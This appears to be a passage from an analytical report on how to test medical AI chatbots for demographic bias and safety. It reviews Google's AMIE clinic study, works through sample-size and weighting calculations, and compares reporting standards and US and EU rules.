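Researchers have replicated some of these findings on later models. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels and a control. Its decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's, and seemed to vary more on several measures. This suggests that general improvements in a model do not remove the problem, although newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

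*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a study from May 2026, is more relevant to current practice because it applied the Mount Sinai test to OpenEvidence, a tool tens of thousands of US physicians use every day. OpenEvidence bases its answers on medical literature. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, it was consistent on urgency, tests and treatment, but its recommendations for mental health screening differed sharply between groups. Perhaps published guidelines keep a model consistent, but stereotypes influence its answers more when those guidelines are vague.

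The evidence on invented patients and writing style comes from older models. The Flinders study used o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, and the second MIT study used GPT-4o and four open models. FairMedAgent included a more recent model, identified as Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers contradicted each other in 6.7% of comparisons, but that figure measures noise rather than bias.

A hospital can easily run these tests on any model it is considering. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 800 calls to the model to measure the noise floor with ten runs of 16 cases, and each additional patient group would need about the same number. A larger set of cases would need more calls, but the hospital could draw the cases from its own anonymised records, which would also make the results more relevant to its patients.

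## Google's clinic study of 98 patients and how a larger study would be sampled

Written cases cannot show how well a model works with people who are unwell and waiting to see a doctor. Google tested this in Boston in 2025 with the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and then suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that 100 patients used AMIE before an urgent appointment and 98 of them then saw a clinician. Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced its publication on Google's blog in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

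Google's clinic study was a feasibility study, a small first test of whether a larger one would be practical and safe. Every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the work.

### Who took part

The clinic, a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, has about 40,000 patients. Participants had to be adults already registered there who had an urgent appointment for a single complaint that staff had judged not to be an emergency. Their records had to list English as their primary language. They also needed an account on the clinic's website and a laptop or desktop computer, because a doctor had to watch the chat by screen sharing. The researchers excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from the hospital's ethics board, and mental health complaints because nobody had yet tested AMIE on them.

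Patients booked 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 eligible people agreed by phone to take part. The other visits include people who did not qualify and people who declined, so these figures do not give a refusal rate. Recruitment was slow, and the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50. Of the 140, 20 never completed the consent form and six missed the chat. Another 14 started but dropped out, mostly because of technical failures or departures from the protocol. In two of those cases, the patient turned out to want help with pregnancy or mental health, regardless of the reason given in the booking.

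Of the 98 patients analysed, 68% were women, 49% were white, 26% Black, 8% Hispanic and 5% Asian. English was the home language of 86%. Patients under 50 made up 51% of the sample, 39% were 50 or older, and the rest gave no age. Brodeur and colleagues write that the sample was younger than the clinic's urgent patients but otherwise largely matched them, which they take as a sign that the results generalise. The shares of women and white patients were close to the clinic's 74% and 52%.

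But age is an exception. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, and the supervising doctors reported that older patients often needed long chats because they typed slowly, took many medicines or had complicated histories. The study therefore had too few of the patients who probably find AMIE hardest to use. Requiring a computer probably made this worse, as the researchers acknowledge.

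### What happened in the chats

One of seven internal medicine physicians supervised each chat live and could stop it if someone was in danger, if the AI was causing serious distress, if its advice might do harm, or if the patient asked. No supervisor stopped a chat, but they added something on three occasions: one ruled out a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), written after the *Lancet* publication, reports that doctors corrected or added to up to six chats.

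Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its first choice was right in 55 (56%). With 98 patients, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, so their final diagnoses were not fully independent of it. In the 52 cases where no test confirmed the diagnosis, AMIE would appear correct whenever the clinician adopted its suggestion, even if the suggestion was wrong. This probably does not explain most of AMIE's measured accuracy, which was also high, though somewhat lower, in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

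For each case, three physicians from a panel of eight also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. The panel found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the medical record and seeing AMIE's transcript.

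The panel was not supposed to know the source of each plan. Its members guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the panel could often tell. Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless present the 59% as evidence that the blinding worked.

The study succeeded as a feasibility test and produced information that anyone planning a larger trial needs. The team reviewed all the data from the first ten patients before continuing. They found problems that a simulation would have missed, such as patients struggling with logins and microphone permissions. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of these they had not had a chance to read the transcript, and in 33 of the other 44 they found it helpful. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but fewer than half thought AMIE seemed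 honest or would keep their information confidential, and trust was lower than among the actors who played patients in Google's earlier tests.

### How high the stop rate could be

Seeing no stopped chats among 98 patients does not mean that the true rate is zero. The calculation used earlier for HealthBench's 14 questions about suicide and self-harm gives the highest plausible stop rate f, or upper 95% bound, for n independent chats:

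f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 98 patients this gives 3.0%. The rule of three approximates it as 3/n, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Some researchers instead quote the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is 3.7% here.

A stop rate of 3% would mean about 44 stopped chats if all 1,452 urgent visits had begun with AMIE. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

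The bound rises quickly for smaller groups. For ten patients it is 26%. The numbers of patients below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Patients | Upper 95% bound on the stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone analysed | 98 | 3% |
| Aged 50 or over | 38 | 8% |
| Black | 25 | 11% |
| Hispanic | 8 | 31% |
| Asian | 5 | 45% |

The study provides almost no information about stop rates among Asian or Hispanic patients, so these high bounds are not evidence that AMIE is dangerous for them.

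Even the 3% bound assumes that AMIE was a single system throughout the study. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. If the two versions differ in safety, each needs its own bound, which would be roughly 6% for about 50 chats.

A stop depends on the supervisor as well as the chatbot. Seven doctors from one hospital decided what counted as potential harm, and the bound does not account for doctors elsewhere who might be stricter. Corrections may be a more sensitive measure, and an unsupervised chatbot would have no doctor to make them. If supervisors corrected or added to six of 100 chats, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 2% to 13%.

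The bound applies only to patients like those who took part. None of them needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency in practice. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge both points but still conclude that conversational AI can be safe for most urgent complaints. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, under live supervision, serious problems were uncommon among English-speaking patients who had a computer and had already been screened for emergencies.

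### How many patients a comparison needs

AMIE's 90% accuracy has a margin of error of 6 points, so its true accuracy could be 85%. Comparing accuracy between two groups of patients is even harder, because both figures are uncertain.

Suppose that a chatbot lists the right diagnosis for 90% of one group and 85% of another. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, which is the significance level. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is the study's power. The number of patients needed in each group is

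n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. A true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. The formula finds the sample size at which 5 points equals 2.8 standard errors:

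n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 683, rounded up

The study therefore needs 1,366 patients in all, nearly 14 times as many as in Boston. The number needed rises steeply as the gap shrinks. About 200 patients per group would be enough to detect a difference between 90% and 80%, but detecting one between 90% and 87.5% would take about 2,500 per group. Researchers therefore have to decide how small a gap would still matter to patients before they recruit anyone.

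### Oversampling and weighting back

Those figures assume two groups of equal size. If the group with the lower accuracy makes up only 10% of patients, a sample that matches the population will contain nine times as many people from the larger group. The total needed is then

N = 7.84 × (0.09/0.9 + 0.1275/0.1) / 0.0025 ≈ 4,300

The smaller group contributes 1.275 of the 1.375 in the brackets, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from it. Even if the study recruited an unlimited number of patients from the larger group, it would still need about 400 from the smaller one.

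Researchers can reduce the total from about 4,300 patients to 1,366 by oversampling the smaller group until it makes up half the sample. This requires much less supervision and grading, but may require more screening. To find 683 members of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, staff would have to check about 6,830 people. That is easy if the medical record contains the relevant detail, such as age, but expensive if someone has to phone each patient to ask about income or reading ability.

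An oversampled study gives the wrong overall score until researchers weight it. In this example, the plain average is 87.5%, because half the patients come from the group with 85% accuracy. Each patient's weight should be

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

The weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the larger group and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the smaller one. The weighted score is 0.5 × 1.8 × 90% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 85% = 89.5%, which is the correct figure for the population.

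Weighting makes the overall score less precise, because half the patients now count for very little. With 1,366 patients, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Equal groups, weighted back | Proportional sample |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for the smaller group | 2.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Margin of error for the whole population | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Chance of detecting the 5-point gap | 80% | 35% |

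The equal design is clearly better here because it loses less than half a point of precision overall and more than doubles the chance of finding the gap. Designers of a study with many subgroups cannot make them all equal, so they must choose the few comparisons that matter most and accept wide margins of error for the rest.

Neither weighting nor Oxford's stratified recruitment can make up for leaving out people who had no chance of selection, such as older patients in Boston without a computer. Lending participants a tablet or letting a relative type for them would help more than any adjustment afterwards.

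### Why the number of clinics matters

The formulas so far treat every patient as independent. Patients at the same clinic are more alike than that, because they share a neighbourhood, a booking system and often the same doctors. If the chatbot does badly with one of them for a local reason, it will probably do badly with others there too. Each additional patient from the same clinic therefore adds less information than a patient from a new one. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

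design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinic, and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation due to differences between clinics. If ρ is 0.02, an invented but modest value, and average accuracy is 87.5%, clinics' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points.

The design effect applies in full when the two groups attend different clinics, as rural and urban patients usually do. The 1,366 patients then become:

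| Patients per clinic | Design effect | Patients needed | Clinics needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1,612 | 162 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 2,705 | 55 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 6,803 | 35 |

Collecting more patients at each clinic reduces the number of clinics needed, but the study would need at least 28 even if each one supplied a million patients. If both groups attend the same clinics, the numbers needed rise less, because a clinic where the chatbot does badly with everyone lowers both groups' scores without changing the gap between them. Researchers would still need enough clinics to see whether the gap varies among them.

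The Boston study took place at one clinic, so it can't be used to estimate ρ. Its margin of error covers only the variation expected from sampling other patients at that clinic. The uncertainty about results at a rural clinic with one doctor and no affiliated academic hospital is larger by an unknown amount.

### One large study or repeated local ones

Many researchers would want a study with dozens of clinics before a model's release. McKinney and colleagues, for example, recommend external validation, which means testing a model at sites other than the one where it was developed. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial in the USA with the healthcare provider Included Health. Randomisation would supply the comparison group that the Boston study lacked, and a national sample should be more varied. But a trial in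 virtual care can enrol only people who already see doctors online, so it may again miss the patients least able to use a chatbot.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that this kind of study answers the wrong question. Researchers often choose validation datasets because they are available, and good results at a few hospitals do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Many models also use information about how a hospital runs, which differs between hospitals for good reasons. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

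Youssef and colleagues' main example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After criticism of its performance at individual hospitals, its developer announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients. They see this as an admission that one universal model was never realistic.

They propose validating the model locally at every site before it goes into use, and again at intervals afterwards. A hospital would first run the model on its past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, on current patients but with nobody acting on the output, and compare the results with what happened. The hospital could use the same data to adjust the model. Later rounds would catch changes in the patients or in how staff respond to the model's advice.

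Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, agree that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, but conclude instead that no prediction model is ever finally validated. They still want larger and better validation studies, partly to measure how much performance varies, and they want models to be monitored and updated.

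That last aim makes a broad study more useful than Youssef and colleagues suggest. In the example above, a multi-site study would show that accuracy averages 87.5% and that most clinics' true accuracy lies between about 78% and 97%. A clinic outside the study could then see how far accuracy for its own patients might be from the average. If the range were only 86% to 89%, local validation would matter much less.

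Both papers are about prediction models, which produce a risk score from fixed data, and the argument changes somewhat for a chatbot. A hospital that rents a language model usually cannot retrain it, but it can change the instructions. Silent mode is also harder because a chatbot has to talk to patients to collect information. It is still possible for part of the output, such as the treatment plans AMIE wrote for each patient, which the researchers stored without showing them to patients or their clinicians.

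The argument for repeated testing is in one respect stronger for chatbots, because developers replace language models often. The Boston team changed theirs halfway through a study of 100 people. A two-year multi-site trial may produce excellent evidence about a model that clinics no longer use. Repeating the trial for each new version would be impractical, but a clinic could rerun a set of local test cases in a day.

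But local tests cannot replace the large study. Very few clinics could recruit 683 patients from a minority group, or observe 3,000 chats to rule out a harm that affects one in 1,000. If every clinic had to discover such harms on its own, many patients would be exposed before anyone noticed the pattern. It makes sense to run a broad study first, to look for gaps between groups and uncommon harms, and then a smaller local check for problems specific to the clinic.

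### A local audit in five steps

*Framework for bias evaluation in large language models in healthcare settings* (Templin and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) offers a procedure for the local part. Orion Health's *Trustworthy AI in healthcare* summarises its five steps. For example, a hypothetical clinic could apply them to a chatbot that would interview patients before appointments and flag anyone who needs to be seen the same day.

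1. The auditors meet the people affected and agree on the purpose, the measures and how much risk is tolerable. The clinic's doctors and patients decide to ask whether the chatbot flags urgent problems equally often for poor and better-off patients, and that a gap of 5 points would be unacceptable.
2. They calibrate the test to the clinic's population and generate synthetic cases that resemble it. The clinic takes the mix of ages, illnesses and languages from its records. It also calculates how many cases it needs.
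3. They run the audit with perturbation tests, such as the demographic-swap test.
4. They check the results against the values of clinicians and other stakeholders. The clinic's doctors might accept a difference that reflects a real medical need and reject one that reflects a stereotype.
5. They keep evaluating the model in actual care.

The calculation in step 2 gives a smaller number than for two groups of patients, because each case serves as its own control. A good approximation is

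pairs = 7.84 × share of cases in which the answer changes / gap²

Suppose changing the patient's income adds a flag in 5% of cases and removes one in 10%. The answer then changes in 15% of cases and the gap is 5 percentage points, so the clinic needs about 470 cases (7.84 × 0.15/0.05²), each in two versions. Random changes in the chatbot's answers would increase that number, so the clinic should measure them first.

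A small clinic could complete the first four steps without enrolling any patients. The synthetic cases would match its population on paper, which would correct the most obvious composition errors. But like any swap test, they could not show how often the chatbot fails people who are actually poor, which only step 5 can measure.

### Clinics with few patients and few staff

Small clinics run into difficulty at step 5. The Boston practice has 181 doctors and nurse practitioners, and it took most of a year to complete 100 chats. Every chat needed a supervising physician, three more physicians to grade it and a review of the patient's record eight weeks later. A clinic with 2,000 patients that recruited the same share of them would have completed five chats in that time. If regulators or insurers required such a study from every clinic, small ones would either give up on the technology or certify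 that they had tested it without doing the study.

One reply is that a local check can be much smaller than a research study. Youssef and colleagues point out that even a little local data, collected over a short period, can help to adapt a model to a site. It can also reveal a serious failure. Suppose a large study found 90% accuracy, and a clinic checks 50 of its own cases and raises an alarm if it finds ten or more errors. The chances of an alarm are:

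| True accuracy at the clinic | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 85% | 21% |
| 75% | 84% |

Testing the chatbot on 50 cases would usually show whether it does much worse at this clinic than elsewhere, but would usually miss a 5-point drop. If a network of 30 clinics repeated the test every three months, about three tests a year across the network would raise a false alarm, and a second batch of cases would show that most of these alarms were false.

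Clinics could also pool their tests. If thirty clinics each graded 50 cases with the same rubric, they would have 1,500 cases, enough to examine some subgroups that no single clinic could. They could share graders and a statistician. The developer could pay for both, since it benefits from the results, but the clinics should choose the cases and the graders.

Pooling can improve each clinic's own estimate as well. The usual method takes a weighted average of the clinic's result and the network's, where the clinic's weight is

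w = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 cases and ρ = 0.02, the weight w on a clinic's own result is about 0.5. If the network's average is 87.5% and one clinic scores 78%, the best estimate for that clinic is about 83%, because its low score is probably partly bad luck and partly real. With 200 cases, w would be 0.8.

Averaging works well if the clinics are broadly similar. But a clinic that mainly treats recent refugees may have worse results for reasons that apply nowhere else in the network, and averaging would then make a real problem look half as large. Such a clinic should give its own result more weight and grade another hundred cases before accepting the more reassuring average.

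## What reporting standards and laws require

A clinic that audited a chatbot using the five steps above would do more than most rules require. Some rules only require developers to report who was in a test, so a company could comply by stating that 1% of its test patients were over 75. Others require the test patients to represent the people the model will serve, so the same company would have to recruit more older patients. As of early December 2026, the reporting standards are voluntary, the main US disclosure rule is about to end, and the European requirement for representative data does not yet apply.

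### STANDING Together and the make-up of datasets

STANDING Together is a set of recommendations for documenting and using the health data behind medical AI. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, clinicians, regulators and company representatives, according to the University of Birmingham's *New standards released to ensure medical AI is safe and effective*. The organisers used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on drafts over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. HTN (2025) reports that they also ran a public consultation and an international interview study.

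STANDING Together's *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* contains 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for people who compile datasets, and the first of these is to provide a plain-language summary. Compilers should also report patients' age, sex, gender, race, ethnicity and other important characteristics, and state the dataset's limitations. The other 11 are for people who use the data, and should help them find and reduce biases that could worsen health inequalities.

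The organisers meant the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist. They argue that every dataset has limitations, so readers should count a failure to report any as a limitation too. The recommendations are binding only where a journal, funder or buyer adopts them. The developer of a general chatbot could follow them when building a health benchmark, but does not have to.

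These requirements also fit some benchmarks awkwardly. The Fitbit prompts discussed earlier describe invented patients, so a table of ages would show what the developers chose to write rather than the ages of real patients. The prompts' documentation would need to make that clear.

### What TRIPOD-LLM asks about patients and raters

TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a reporting checklist for research papers on language models in medicine. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and the model's task.

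Researchers should report where the patient data came from, how representative the data are, and how many participants each dataset has, with their main characteristics. They should also report how many people labelled the data, how much of it was labelled by more than one person, how often the labellers agreed, and what background and experience they had. OncoDaily (2025) notes that the whole checklist addresses bias and fairness. But a paper can discuss fairness at every stage without giving separate results for older patients.

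Full reporting can also reveal a weakness without correcting it, as when the first Med-PaLM paper disclosed that each answer had only one rater.

Evidence on how well studies comply is indirect. The reviews of ophthalmology and paediatric studies described earlier found vague descriptions of data sources and few subgroup analyses. Reporting clearly had room to improve, but many of those studies predate TRIPOD-LLM, so the reviews don't show whether the checklist has helped.

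Researchers use the checklist only if their journal requires it or they choose to. It can cover a general chatbot if somebody publishes a study of one, but a company that releases a chatbot without publishing a study does not have to complete it.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement that tests represent the patients a system will serve. It applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act uses "validation data" to mean data that help developers tune a model, and "testing data" to mean data for the independent check before sale. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will serve and take account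 of where and in what setting it will be used. Providers must look for biases and gaps in the data.

The high-risk category includes systems that triage emergency patients and AI in products that need an outside assessment before sale, such as many medical devices. A company that marketed a chatbot for diagnosing patients would probably fall within it. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because many people ask it about their health. Its developer has separate duties under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but those do not include Article 10.

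The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as *Digital Omnibus AI* by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains. The firm also lists a new mechanism for relief in particular sectors, so the duties on medical devices could still become lighter.

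One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures. "Sufficiently representative" badly needs such a standard. A test of 1,000 people may include the right proportion of patients over 75 and still have only 50 of them, too few for a precise result. If the chatbot advises 78% of them correctly, a margin of error of 5 points would take

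n = 1.96² × 0.78 × 0.22 / 0.05² = 264 people over 75

Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether 50 patients from a subgroup are enough. A standard could set a maximum margin of error for each important subgroup, which would push developers to oversample small subgroups.

Companies that build on another developer's language model usually cannot inspect its training data. They control their own testing data, so the requirement is easiest to apply there.

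### The US disclosure rule that ends in December

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal agency, runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers whose certified software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool. These included its intended population, training data, validation method, performance and measures of fairness, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to disclose any use of demographic data and describe everything in plain language.

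People call this set of facts a model card. The rule set no minimum score and did not require the test patients to resemble the hospital's own patients. It could cover a language model inside certified health record software, but not a general chatbot on a patient's phone.

In October 2026, ONC issued a rule, HTI-5, that removes the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools and keep that work under review. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the disclosure duty is still formally in force in early December.

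ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but in the end removed 14. It kept its plan, set out in the proposal *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to remove the model cards entirely. When it proposed this, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the removal in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal anti-discrimination rule.

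The last reason is weak with respect to the anti-discrimination rule, which makes hospitals responsible for discrimination through the tools they use. The model card was one of the few ways a hospital could learn how a tool performed for different groups.

### Anti-discrimination duties under Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The government's online text of the regulation, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), sets out three duties on tools that support clinical decisions:

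- An organisation must not discriminate through its use of them.
- It must make continuing, reasonable efforts to identify uses of tools whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that these duties bind any provider or supplier that receives Medicare payments. They therefore cover nearly every US hospital, but they do not bind a software company just because a hospital buys its product. The duties apply to a hospital's own chatbot if the hospital uses it to support clinical decisions, and to a general chatbot if a doctor consults it about a patient's care, but they do not protect a person who asks the same chatbot for advice at home.

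Hospitals have had to comply with all three since May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remained in force. It is less clear how strictly the government will enforce it. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology pointed to changed priorities, a reorganised department and compliance guides that had disappeared from the department's website.

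In a letter, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) acknowledges that the regulation does not prescribe how to look for risky tools. DLA Piper adds that the regulation does not directly address implicit bias. Both gaps are wider for chatbots. A conventional risk score has a field for age, so a hospital can easily see that it uses age. A chatbot reads whatever the patient types, and lawyers could argue about whether a message in which a patient mentions being 78 counts as an input that measures age. The general ban on discrimination applies either way, but the duty to look for problems may not apply if the message doesn't count.

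A separate provision on language requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care. If they use machine translation for technical text, or where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review the translation. This seems to cover an English chatbot connected to translation software, though reviewing each message in a live conversation would be difficult. It is less clear whether the review requirement applies to a model that writes its replies directly in Spanish, since there is no English original to translate.

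### When the FDA treats a chatbot as a device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether or not it uses generative AI. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, but only if it is for health professionals and they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. A chatbot that gives diagnoses directly to patients does not qualify for that exclusion. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools inside hospital record systems do fall outside device review.

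The law usually doesn't cover a general chatbot either, if its maker does not market it for a medical purpose. Whether the law applies depends mainly on the use the maker intends, so two chatbots can be treated differently even if they give a patient identical advice.

In draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers test on data that represent the intended patients and report performance for subgroups defined by traits such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. Such guidance does not bind companies, even in final form, but a company that needs the agency's permission to sell a device has a strong reason to follow it.

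### A chatbot for patients over 75 and Spanish speakers

Suppose a company sells clinics a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms, suggests a diagnosis and advises how soon to see a doctor. The company tested it on 1,000 English-speaking adults, 12 of them over 75, and reports only that it was right 90% of the time. A clinic wants to offer it to everyone, including patients who speak only Spanish. Would any of these rules have made the company report how well the chatbot serves patients over 75 and patients who speak only Spanish?

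| Rule | Patients over 75 | Spanish speakers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Ages in the dataset | Language, if the compiler considers it important | Voluntary |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Participants' main characteristics, if there is a paper | The same | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Performance for specific groups, where appropriate | Probably the same | From August 2028 for medical devices |
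| US model cards | Validation and fairness measures, only inside certified software | No specific duty | Ends 28 December |
| Section 1557 | No report, but the clinic must not discriminate by age | No report, but the clinic must provide meaningful access | In force |
| FDA device review | Likely to come up in review | Less likely to come up | In force, though subgroup results are only a recommendation |

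The AI Act comes closest to requiring the figures. In addition to Article 10, Article 13 requires companies to give buyers instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups it is meant to serve. A company that sold the chatbot to European clinics for patients of all ages would find it hard to argue that age was irrelevant. But this duty does not yet apply, and the information would go to the clinic, not necessarily to patients.

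For now, a US clinic would mostly have to ask the company how its chatbot performed for different groups of patients. If the company replied that the chatbot was right for all 12 patients over 75, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 22%, by the formula used for AMIE's stop rate. The company could give no figure for Spanish speakers. The standard profile of questions that Rajkomar and colleagues propose would have revealed both gaps before the clinic signed a contract.

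For a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose, none of the binding rules in the table would make the developer report either result.

### Cost and delay

Developers object that these requirements are expensive and slow. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, and Pennic gives the annual figure behind this as $108.1 million, discounted at 7% and continuing indefinitely. The value today of a saving that continues for ever is

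annual saving / discount rate = $108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

which matches the published total apart from rounding. The calculation covers the whole rule, including 14 abandoned criteria, many of them for outdated technology. It does not show how much the model cards cost, and it says nothing of what hospitals will spend to obtain the same information themselves.

Reporting the make-up of a test is inexpensive because the developer has already run it. Finding 264 patients over 75, or repeating a trial in Spanish, can be expensive, and patients may go without a useful tool in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to require every developer to disclose the make-up of its tests, but to require larger samples only for uses where a mistake could do serious harm. The AI Act takes a similar approach with its high-risk category, though the European delay shows that demanding rules also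 take longer to put into practice.

### Privacy, and categories that don't travel

Testers cannot compare patient groups unless they know which patients belong to each. The GDPR, the European data protection law, gives special protection to data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and companies need a specific legal ground to use it. The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data, under strict safeguards, when they needed it to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment extends the legal basis for some processing of this kind.

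Privacy is a much weaker excuse for omitting results by age or language, because the GDPR does not include either in its special categories of data. Both are still personal data, and a preferred language can suggest ethnic origin, but a developer can usually record an age band and a language without learning anything more sensitive.

Publishing results for small groups can identify patients. If a clinic reported the results of its only three Somali-speaking patients, their neighbours might recognise them. Clinics can reduce this risk by pooling results and publishing them only for groups above a minimum size, but the published figures then leave out the smallest groups. People may also decline to state their ethnicity, and those who decline may differ from those who answer, so developers should report how many answers are missing.

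A worldwide standard with one fixed list of ethnic groups would also produce results that mean little in many countries, because ethnic categories vary from place to place. "Hispanic" is a useful category in Boston but nearly useless in Nairobi, and the study of Chinese models discussed earlier compared an ethnic majority with all minorities together. Section 1557 includes a person's linguistic characteristics in national origin, which suits a country where language often goes with immigration. The same definition would reveal little in Rwanda, where the health workers and their patients share Kinyarwanda.

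Developers can report age and language in every country, then add the groups that matter in each one and explain how they defined those groups. Results for ethnic groups would be hard to compare across countries, but a clinic choosing a chatbot mainly needs to know about its own patients.

### Disclosure that nobody acts on

ONC's argument that clinicians rarely opened the model cards is the most serious objection because it applies to every reporting rule. A doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to study a table of validation results. But according to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some said the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. A hospital could also keep the card and later compare the tool's performance with what the developer promised.

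Neither side has good evidence about those teams. Purchasing committees may have used the cards even though use at the bedside was low, but the comments do not show that the cards changed what hospitals bought. ONC could have looked for hospitals that rejected or adjusted a tool because of its card, though there may have been few because the requirement had been in force for less than two years.

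Nonalgorithmic contrasts the removal with WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. Medicare checked the companies' work and in three months sent compliance demands to four of the six. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This is not an error rate, because some of those requests may have been doubtful cases that the AI rightly left to a person. People outside the programme know these figures only because somebody kept a record and a lawsuit made it public.

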